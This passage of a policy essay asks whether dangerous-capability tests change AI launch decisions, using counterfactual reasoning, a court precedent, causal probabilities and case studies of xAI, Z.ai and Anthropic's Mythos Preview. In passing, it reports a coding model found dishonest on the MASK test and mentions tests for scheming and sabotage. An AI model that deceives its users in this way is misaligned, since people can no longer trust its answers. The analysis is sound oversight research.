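| Contracts with customers | What the company had promised, and what a delay would cost | The contract may allow delays, or set a much later deadline than the real plan |
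| The previous model's schedule | How long the last steps usually take and how often dates slip | The new model may be harder to finish |
| Marketing already prepared | Which abilities and customers the company had in mind | Staff can prepare a campaign long before anyone sets a date |
| Safeguards already under construction | Which protections users would have had anyway | Staff may have started early because they expected a bad result |

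All of this evidence should date from before 10 May. A schedule written afterwards may already reflect the result or make the delay look more damaging than it was.

A planned date is also only a forecast. Suppose the company's record suggests that, after a good result, the launch had a 70% chance of being on time, a 20% chance of slipping by one week and a 10% chance of slipping by three. The expected delay would then have been:

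0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 21 = 3.5 days

The actual launch slipped by 21 days, so the best estimate is that the test result added about 17.5 days. A company that credits its safety testing with all 21 days assumes that nothing else could have delayed the launch.

The same applies to safeguards. If engineers had already planned to finish a new misuse filter by 25 May, users would have had it on 1 June whatever the test found, so only additions to that plan can be attributed to the result. But the engineers may have started the filter because an early version of the model looked dangerous, in which case the filter should be attributed to an earlier result.

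When a model passes, the best evidence is what leaders had planned to do if the result was bad, such as OpenAI's reported fallback plan for GPT-4o. The historian Niall Ferguson would accept only alternatives that people demonstrably considered and wrote down at the time. Levy finds this too strict, because people don't write everything down and some records are lost.

If nobody at the company discussed delaying the launch, the reason matters. Leaders might have overlooked the option because a message never reached them, in which case it is easy to imagine them choosing to delay. But if they didn't discuss it because they thought a delay would cost too much, a bad test result would probably not have changed their minds.

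### When something else would have delayed the launch

Two reasons can each be enough to delay a launch, as with the chip shortage discussed earlier. Suppose the developer also lacked the chips to launch before 22 June. Checking each reason separately would then suggest that neither made a difference, even though the model would have come out on 1 June without either.

The company could then truthfully say that the result was enough to make it wait, but not that its testing kept a dangerous model from the public for three weeks, because the public would have waited anyway. The first claim still helps predict what the company will do next time, when it may have plenty of chips.

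Outsiders will rarely be sure that the other reason was enough to cause the delay. If they think there is a 40% chance that the chip shortage alone would have caused the whole delay, and that nothing else but the test result could have, that leaves a 60% chance that at least part of the delay depended on the test result.

A second reason might also have led to the same decision if the first had been absent. A Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often described as a cause of the United States' escalation of the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would be along shortly. If he was right, the attack affected when the United States escalated the war, but not whether it did.

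Suppose that in the hypothetical launch the company had enough chips on 12 May, but a fire on 25 May closed a data centre and would have pushed any launch back to 15 June. The decision to change the date still depended on the hacking result, because it was made on 12 May, before anyone knew about the fire. But users would not have had the model before 15 June anyway, so the result accounts for only the last week of the three-week delay. If the fire had happened on 3 June, it would have been too late to postpone the launch, and the result would account for the whole delay.

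Another test could also have delayed the launch anyway. If an outside team was due to examine the model on 20 May and would have found the same hacking ability, the company would probably have delayed the launch then, even without the 10 May result. The delay still depended on testing, so it would be wrong to conclude from the second test that tests don't matter to this company.

### How courts handle mixed reasons

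American courts face a similar problem when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) concerned Fred Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher whose school board decided in 1971 not to renew his contract. The superintendent said he lacked tact and gave two examples: Doyle had told a radio station about a new dress code for teachers, and he had made obscene gestures to students. The Constitution protected the call to the radio station but not the gestures.

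A lower court ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision to drop him. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. If the board would have dropped Doyle anyway, ordering it to take him back would leave him better off than if he had never made the call.

The Court first required Doyle to show that the call was a motivating factor. If he did, the board had to show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the call. Showing that it could have done so was not enough, since it could legally have let an untenured teacher go for no reason at all. When the case went back to the lower courts, the board proved that it would have made the same decision, and Doyle lost.

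This is now called the same-decision defence, and it remains important in free-speech cases, according to MTSU's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*. In a later labour case, the U.S. Supreme Court also let the National Labor Relations Board put this burden on employers.

Doyle's lawyer warned the justices that hardly anyone teaches for five years without doing something objectionable, so a school board can always add a few respectable reasons to a bad one. A company can do the same with a delayed launch, because nearly every large software project has some unfinished work that could explain the delay. A list of such problems shows only that the company could have postponed the launch even without the bad test result.

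Suppose the company produces the memo of 12 May, which gives the hacking result as the reason for the delay. Under the *Mt. Healthy* rule, a critic who says the launch would have slipped anyway would then have to prove it. This is reasonable in court, where each side can demand the other's documents. An outside critic can't do that, so a company could win the argument by keeping its schedule secret. It would be fairer to shift the burden of proof to the critic only after the company has published the launch plan it had before the result.

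The rule suits other disputes better. For example, a critic might show that a company moved its launch forward after a competitor's announcement, and the company might reply that it would have chosen the same date anyway because the model had passed its tests. In that dispute, the company both claims that its decision would have been the same and has the records that could prove it.

### The probability that a delay needed the result

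The *Mt. Healthy* standard of "more likely than not" implies a probability, and statisticians have worked out how to estimate such probabilities from past cases. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would not have happened without a cause, given that both happened. For a launch, it is the chance that a delay after a bad test result would not have happened without that result.

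Suppose 40% of launches slip after a bad result and 10% slip without one. Under two assumptions, the probability of necessity is:

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75%

In other words, of 100 launches with a bad test result, 40 are delayed. About 10 of those would have been delayed anyway, so the result caused the other 30 delays, or 75% of the total.

The probability that a bad result caused a delay is above 50% whenever bad results more than double the rate of delays. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubling of risk before holding someone responsible for harm. If a company delays 25% of its launches without a bad result and 40% after one, the probability is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40, or 37.5%, which would not meet that standard.

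One of the two assumptions is no confounding, meaning that, without their bad results, the launches that had them would have run late as often as the rest. This may well be false, because the largest and most ambitious models are probably more likely both to have dangerous abilities and to run late. If 20% of the launches with bad results would have run late anyway, instead of 10%, the probability of necessity falls to (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 50%.

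The other assumption, monotonicity, is that a bad result never prevents a launch delay. A bad result could prevent one if, for example, leaders responded by dropping a risky feature that would have taken three more weeks to finish.

Without this assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. Suppose that a bad result keeps five of the 100 launches on time in this way. Then only five of the 10 launches that would have slipped anyway still do. Since 40 slip in total, the other 35, or 87.5%, would not have slipped without the result. If all 10 stayed on time, none of the 40 delays would have happened without it.

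A launch can also have more than two outcomes. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with a natural order, such as a full release, a restricted release, a delay and a cancellation. If a company restricted access after a bad result, an analyst could then ask how likely the company would otherwise have been to do something else and, separately, how likely it would have been to choose a full release.

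Nobody seems to have a dataset of AI releases that could supply these rates. Developers seldom publish planned launch dates, may never announce a model they drop, and have no common definition of a bad result.

Even complete records might cover too few launches. If four of 10 launches with a bad result were delayed, and one of 10 without, the formula again gives 75%. But if two launches in the second group had been delayed, the answer would be 50%, and if none had, it would be 100%.

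Even good rates would describe only an average launch. For a particular launch, an analyst could start from the 75% and update it with Bayes' rule, as before.

### Without the result or without any testing

"Without the test" can mean several different things, and they lead to different answers:

| What the analyst changes | What can stay the same | What the public would probably have got |
| --- | --- | --- |
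| The hacking test gives a reassuring result | The model, the schedule and the planned safeguards | The same model on 1 June |
| The company skips the hacking test for this model | The model and the safeguards it built after earlier tests | The same model on 1 June, unless the leaders refused to launch it unchecked |
| The company has never tested for dangerous abilities | Very little | Perhaps a different model, on a different date and with different safeguards |

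Influence, as defined earlier, concerns only the first row. Fearon expected cotenability to be easier to satisfy for small causes, such as a single decision, than for big ones, such as nationalism. A test result is a small cause, but a company's whole practice of testing is a much bigger one, because it affects what engineers remove from the training data, which safeguards they build, whom the company hires and how ambitious a model it is willing to train.

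The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads. He assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. According to Levy, the philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railroads. An analyst would make a similar mistake by imagining a company that never tests its models but still has the hacking filter it built after a bad test result two years ago.

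Even the direction of the change is unclear. Without testing, a company might release its models earlier and with fewer protections, or it might not dare to release a powerful model at all, as in the earlier example with a loss of 400. Testing could also encourage a company to train more dangerous models because it trusts its tests to catch any problem in time.

Testing can matter a great deal even if no final result ever changes a launch, because what a company learns from testing one model can make the next one safer.

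## Can developers without safety frameworks serve as a comparison?

Fearon's other way to check a causal claim is to compare real cases. Several AI developers have released strong models without ever publishing a safety framework. If these developers delay and restrict their models about as often as developers with frameworks do, the frameworks may add little.

Comparing developers with and without safety frameworks could suggest whether these promises change launches in general, but not whether a particular test result influenced a particular launch. A developer without a framework can still test a model and act on the findings, and a developer with a framework can ignore it.

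### What to compare

Outsiders can observe four features of a launch, at least in part:

| Feature | What to expect from developers with frameworks, if frameworks matter | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days from finished training to release | A longer wait when a model looks dangerous | A chip shortage or an unfinished product |
| Restricted launches | Limited access for models over a threshold | Too little computing power, or a government order |
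| Safeguards added | New protections against the abilities that tests found | Copying from competitors |
| Reports published | Test results available by launch day | Legal duties or bad press |

The first is the hardest to measure, because developers seldom announce when they finish training a model. Even the release date can be unclear. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a model called Ox Alpha became popular in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before the Chinese company Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. A longer wait also doesn't always mean that a developer was more careful. A framework might shorten the wait if it leads a developer to build safeguards earlier.

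### Who has lacked a framework

No developer had a safety framework before September 2023, so each developer belongs in the comparison group for the period before it published its first one. In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

Some developers without a safety framework had promised to publish one. Sixteen companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not kept it, including the French company Mistral and Z.ai, which signed under its older name, Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

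The group had hardly changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai and urged Mistral to publish one. Moonshot AI was not in the index or on METR's list. None of these five companies seems to have published a framework by early December.

Meta and xAI left the group of developers without safety frameworks earlier. Meta issued version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, and xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Before August, xAI had only a draft.

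### How these developers launched their models

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, as Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4*, without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous capability tests but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The results came six weeks later in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date as the company's framework. The card covers the versions then available to customers and does not give dates for the tests, so outsiders cannot tell which results xAI's leaders had on 9 July.

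A six-week delay looks less unusual when compared with the delays of developers that had frameworks. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards, and OpenAI took about twice as long to publish the one for GPT-4o.

The Chinese developers disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about one model each. For DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, it found no mention of tests for hacking, automated AI research or scheming, though these three companies may have run such tests privately. Meta had a framework, but its Llama 4 report mentioned weapons tests without explaining the methods and did not mention tests for automated AI research or scheming. On this measure, Meta was closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

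Some evidence about Chinese models comes from outside testers. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, published safety tests of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers cannot match a bad result to a launch.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking ability in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which seems to fall between those dates. If so, it came too late to influence the initial release but could have influenced the release of the weights.

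### A delay without a framework

The most useful case is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August 2026 that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai published the weights after vetted security partners had evaluated the model.

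If Z.ai's account is accurate, it delayed a launch because of a dangerous ability, even though it had no published framework. That is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model in July 2025, because Z.ai named the ability that worried it, while Sam Altman said only that OpenAI needed to run more tests.

There are at least three rival explanations. One is government pressure. By late July, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), which cites Reuters. Z.ai may have copied Anthropic and OpenAI, which had begun restricting access to their models' most advanced hacking abilities. Or it may have wanted publicity. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 had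 beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, and a warning about the model's power helps advertise that result.

Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, so outsiders don't know whether a bad report from the security partners would have extended it.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison of launches after adoption would be misleading if the two groups already differed before it. Economists often deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In this invented example, the figures are average days between finishing a model's training and releasing it:

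| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers that adopted a framework | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Developers that did not | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The estimated effect of adopting a framework is:

(75 − 60) − (55 − 50) = 10 days

Comparing the groups only after adoption would give a difference of 20 days, but 10 of those days already separated them before adoption. Comparing only the adopters before and after would give 15 days, but the other group slowed by five days without a framework, so the adopters might have too.

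The method assumes that, without frameworks, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly. If the adopters were building more complicated products and would have slowed by 12 days anyway, their frameworks added only three days.

### Why the estimate would be unreliable

There are very few developers to compare. Suppose five adopt a framework and four do not, and the change in a developer's average wait has a standard deviation of 15 days for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the estimate is 15 × √(1/5 + 1/4), or about 10 days. That is as large as the estimate, so the true effect could easily be zero.

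Developers without frameworks have also tended to have weaker models, which may need less testing, so a quick launch can be a sensible decision for them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, allows them to rely on tests that take little effort as long as their models score well below the leading ones. It also lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with a similar model that someone else has already tested.

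This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model ability, behind two Claude models. However, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders still say a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States.

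A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so delaying release is one of the few precautions it can take. Counting the filters and access limits on each launch would therefore make an open-weight developer look careless even if it had thought hard about the risk. Chinese developers also have commercial and political reasons to publish weights quickly, whether or not they have a framework.

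Governments also affect the two groups differently. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. An analyst who counted this as a restricted launch would wrongly attribute the restriction to Anthropic's framework. Cheung and Wang expect the Chinese government to require security reviews for the most capable open-weight models and to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

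Copying can hide a real effect, and the more developers without frameworks copy from those with them, the smaller the effect appears. Suppose three of the five extra days in the second group came from building safeguards that competitors with frameworks had introduced. Without the copying, that group would have slowed by two days and the estimate would have been 13.

The hardest problem is that developers chose whether to adopt a framework. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and a company that adopts one voluntarily is probably more cautious than most. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of that caution if it stays constant, but not if the company was already becoming more cautious. A developer might also adopt a framework because it expects its next model to be dangerous, in which case it would wait longer before releasing that model even if the framework had no effect.

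### Having a framework is a matter of degree

The calculation also treats all frameworks as the same. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published ones on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the company does not mention it, to 100%.

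| Developer | Overall score | Score for what it will do about risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

Cohere's framework is much closer to no framework than to Anthropic's. xAI counts as an adopter, but its framework scored almost nothing on the part most likely to change a launch. Many companies also write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which doesn't commit them to taking those steps.

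Mixing strong and weak frameworks makes an effect harder to see. If strong ones add 15 days and weak ones add nothing, the average for a group with equal numbers of each is 7.5 days. An analyst might conclude that frameworks do little and miss the large effect of the strong ones.

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. The scores also depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it also considers things such as published research. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

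A more serious limitation is that the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful practices but a vague document would score badly.

Instead of dividing developers into two groups, an analyst could check whether those with higher scores wait longer or impose more restrictions. But Anthropic and OpenAI score so far above the rest that the result would depend mostly on them. They also make some of the most capable models, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a better framework from that of a more dangerous model.

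### One developer before and after adoption

Comparing a developer with its own past avoids some of these problems, since its country, owners and attitude to risk change less than they differ between companies. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is the best available example:

| Model | Framework | What xAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Draft only | Published test results six weeks after launch |
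| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | About a week old | Launched the model although it failed the honesty threshold |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | In force | Said it had tested the model's behaviour before release |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Revised in December 2025 | Published a card dated within a week of launch |
| Grok 4.7, September 2026 | In force | Announced new safeguards for biology and hacking |

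xAI became faster at publishing. It dated the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) 19 September and wrote that it had evaluated the model before release. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that launch on 9 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July.

It is much less clear that xAI's framework changed any launch decision. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest 71.9% of the time on MASK, well over the 50% limit in the framework's August 2025 version. xAI released the model despite this failure, arguing that it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. MASK is an alignment test, so this is only indirect evidence about how xAI treats dangerous capability tests.

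In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that tied crossing a threshold to a deployment decision. The Grok 4.5 card describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology as "sub-threshold", but its biology section does not give the threshold. The model scored 65.5% on a virology test on which human experts average about 22%.

The framework may not have caused the improvement in reporting either. Critics had attacked the Grok 4 launch, and one Anthropic researcher called the lack of a report "reckless". California's Senate Bill 53 then took effect in January 2026, and xAI (2025) wrote that its December framework complied with that law. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these possible causes because they all came within about six months.

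### Tested and untested risks in one model

An analyst can avoid comparing companies or years altogether by comparing different risks in the same model. If test results influence safeguards, a developer should add more protection where its tests found a dangerous ability than where they found little or where it did not test. The Grok 4 card has enough detail to try this:

| Risk | Test result | Filter for harmful requests |
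| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | 60–71% on the virology test, far above human experts | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 83–85% on multiple-choice questions | Yes |
| Hacking | 43% on a set of hacking tasks, and below human professionals in outside tests | None, because xAI thought refusals were enough |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not tested | None mentioned |
| Self-harm and child sexual abuse material | No dangerous capability test | Yes |

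The first four rows are consistent with test results having mattered, and xAI cited the model's strong biology and chemistry abilities as the reason for its biology and chemistry filters. But a developer usually tests for the risks that already worry it, and xAI said it worried less about nuclear weapons because governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. It might therefore have built the same filters without running any tests. The last row shows that it was willing to filter some requests without a capability test.

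The comparison between biology and hacking is therefore more informative than the one between biology and nuclear weapons. xAI tested for danger in both biology and hacking, found more in biology, and built a filter only for biology. Later Grok models also show how the hacking case changed over time. By July 2026, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a different and widely used hacking benchmark, and its card mentions a filter on incoming requests that covers both hacking and biology. Two months later, SpaceX said Grok 4.7 had set records on tests of blocking malicious requests in both areas (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

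So xAI had no separate hacking filter when it judged the ability to be modest, and had one when the ability was greater. We would expect this pattern if the tests influenced its safeguards, but other companies were adding hacking safeguards in the same months, and xAI may have followed them. Even if xAI chose every filter in response to its tests, it could still have launched each model on the same day whatever the tests found.

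### How new laws shrink the comparison group

Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so they can't serve as a comparison. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill has inspired similar approaches in New York and Illinois. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework and base decisions to release a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They can do this without publishing the framework, so a company such as Mistral could have one that outsiders have never seen.

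As these laws take effect, the developers that still lack a safety framework are increasingly Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. They differ from American developers in so many other ways that they make a poor comparison group.

Legal duties solve one problem, because a company that has to adopt a framework did not choose to do so out of caution. If California applies its rules only above a certain size, an analyst could compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. However, Singer and colleagues treat which companies the law should cover as an open question, and there may never be more than a handful near the threshold. The law also introduced whistleblower protections and penalties, so any change in launches could be due to those instead of the frameworks.

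Once every large developer has a framework, the more useful comparison is between those that follow theirs and those that do not. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. If the group is right, a count of published frameworks would count OpenAI as an adopter for a launch in which it did not follow its framework.

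## Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. The company gave access only to selected partners, and only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, the main reason for withholding the model was its hacking ability.

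If Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its test results, then dangerous capability tests changed who could use a frontier model. Sceptics suggested instead that Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell the model widely, wanted publicity, or expected to profit from choosing who got access.

### From internal use to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version, and version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
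| Late February | Nicholas Carlini tests the model's hacking ability |
| Probably March | The first outside partners get access |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes the system card |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public |

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The review was successful, so it does not explain why Anthropic withheld the model from the public six weeks later.

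The first hoop test is whether Anthropic's leaders had the hacking results before they decided. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Carlini, a researcher Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried Mythos one evening in February, just after the company opened it for internal review. If that review began with the internal release on 24 February, Carlini started testing more than five weeks before the announcement.

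Anthropic must have chosen its first partners before 7 April. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes the company's announcement that many partners had already used the model "for several weeks". Carlini's first results probably still came before Anthropic chose those partners, so the hacking explanation seems to pass the hoop test. But the date of the decision isn't public, and Anthropic could have planned a restricted release while the model was still in training.

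It is also unclear how long the restriction delayed a general release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June, when stronger hacking safeguards were in place. Internal use began 105 days before the release of Fable 5, but ordinary testing and preparation would have taken some of that time. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the restriction delayed public access by 63 days.

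### What the hacking tests found

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, and it solved each one in all 10 attempts. Anthropic considered this test too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, succeeded on 67%.

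A test on the Firefox browser showed a larger difference. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a test from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview identified the most useful flaws and built attacks from them very reliably.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. It still did better than the older models. Across the tests, it used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

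Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and build attacks on them without human help. Outside testers found that an early version could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other frontier model had done. They estimated that the attack would take an expert more than 10 hours, and concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security.

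These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, but they do not by themselves show that Anthropic restricted the model because of the danger.

### A decision that the policy did not require

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The hacking results may therefore have influenced the launch even though the policy's thresholds did not.

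The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and AI that greatly accelerates research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low in all these areas. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this. So by Anthropic's own assessment, the policy did not prevent a general release.

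The footnote is fairly credible because Anthropic would have looked better if it had said that its safety policy worked as intended. But a decision made outside the policy is harder for others to check. Anthropic did not say which hacking results would have let it release the model, so nobody can compare the results with a standard set in advance.

Hacking was not a major category in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *Claude Mythos The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls this omission "kind of wild" because Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. A reader suggested instead that Anthropic knew it could not responsibly release such models and deliberately moved the problem to Project Glasswing, its programme for giving partners access.

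Both interpretations may overstate how much Anthropic knew. It had evidence that the model was very capable, but if Carlini started testing only after staff got access on 24 February, the company issued the policy before it had his results. Any earlier hacking tests would matter a great deal, but their dates are not public.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

*The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued on the day of the announcement that hardware was the real constraint and that Anthropic could not afford to run the model. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a similar theory, in which large new deals for computing power later made the June release possible.

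If a shortage of computing power was the whole explanation, Anthropic must have gained more of it, or reduced how much the model needed, before June. This is a hoop test, meaning that failing it would rule out the explanation but passing it would not prove it. The reported deals are consistent with passing, but a fast-growing AI company would probably sign such deals anyway, and they provide no computing power until the chips are running. The dates when new data centres began serving customers would be much better evidence.

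The price of Fable 5 is weak evidence for the shortage theory. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes), twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that the model was expensive to run, although a company can also charge more for a better product. The price also raises a problem for the theory, because Anthropic could have limited demand in April by charging a high price or capping each customer's use. Only a severe shortage would have required it to exclude the public entirely.

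The terms for partners fit the hacking explanation better than the explanation that Anthropic was short of computing power. A company short of computing power needs to limit how much customers use a model, but has little reason to care whether they use it for cybersecurity or accounting. Searching large amounts of software for flaws can also take a lot of computing power.

Suppose an analyst initially considers the hacking results and a shortage equally likely to be the main reason. The analyst thinks Anthropic had a 60% chance of adopting a cybersecurity-only rule if the hacking results were the main reason, and a 10% chance if a shortage was. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the probability of the hacking explanation from 50% to 86%. Someone who suspects that Anthropic would have disguised a shortage as caution might replace the 10% with 40%, which would raise the probability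 to only 60%. These numbers are illustrative, but the disagreement is mostly about how willing Anthropic would be to mislead people.

Anthropic has implicitly denied that it withheld Mythos Preview for lack of resources. In October, Amodei included the wait for hacking safeguards in a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. If Anthropic couldn't have served more customers anyway, it would have lost little by waiting. But his statement is weak evidence, because he was defending Anthropic against a critic and had a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice.

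Both explanations could be true. A shortage might have prevented a full release in April while the hacking results determined which partners got the model.

### Publicity and commercial advantage

Landymore wrote in Futurism that people could see the restriction as either responsible or an expertly executed "hype maneuver". Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who think Anthropic exaggerates danger to market its models, since the company released Fable 5 only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. But it also accepts that Mythos probably was better at hacking and that the cautious release was justified.

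A publicity motive is difficult to test because it fits so much of the evidence. A loud announcement, a long restriction and a quick release could all attract attention. In June, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would welcome attention, but also revenue, so the filing is only weak evidence of a publicity motive. It is even weaker evidence about the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made at least two months earlier.

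A desire for publicity explains how Anthropic announced the model better than why the company withheld it, because Anthropic could have advertised the same test results while selling the model to everyone. The best evidence that it withheld the model for publicity would be a record showing that staff expected the restriction itself to attract more business than it lost.

Stratechery also argues that Anthropic's safety decisions tend to suit its business. Competitors can train cheaper models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation, so keeping a model private protects the work that went into it. Selective access can also strengthen relationships with important customers. Mythos Preview's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

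Anthropic's terms of access were a strange choice if it mainly wanted to give favoured customers an advantage. Partners could use the model only to protect software, not to build better products. They included Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Anthropic benefited from using the model internally. Its technical staff estimated, on average, that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thought its overall research progress had less than doubled in speed. Anthropic could have had this benefit after a general release too, but withholding the model gave it an extra advantage because most competitors could not use it.

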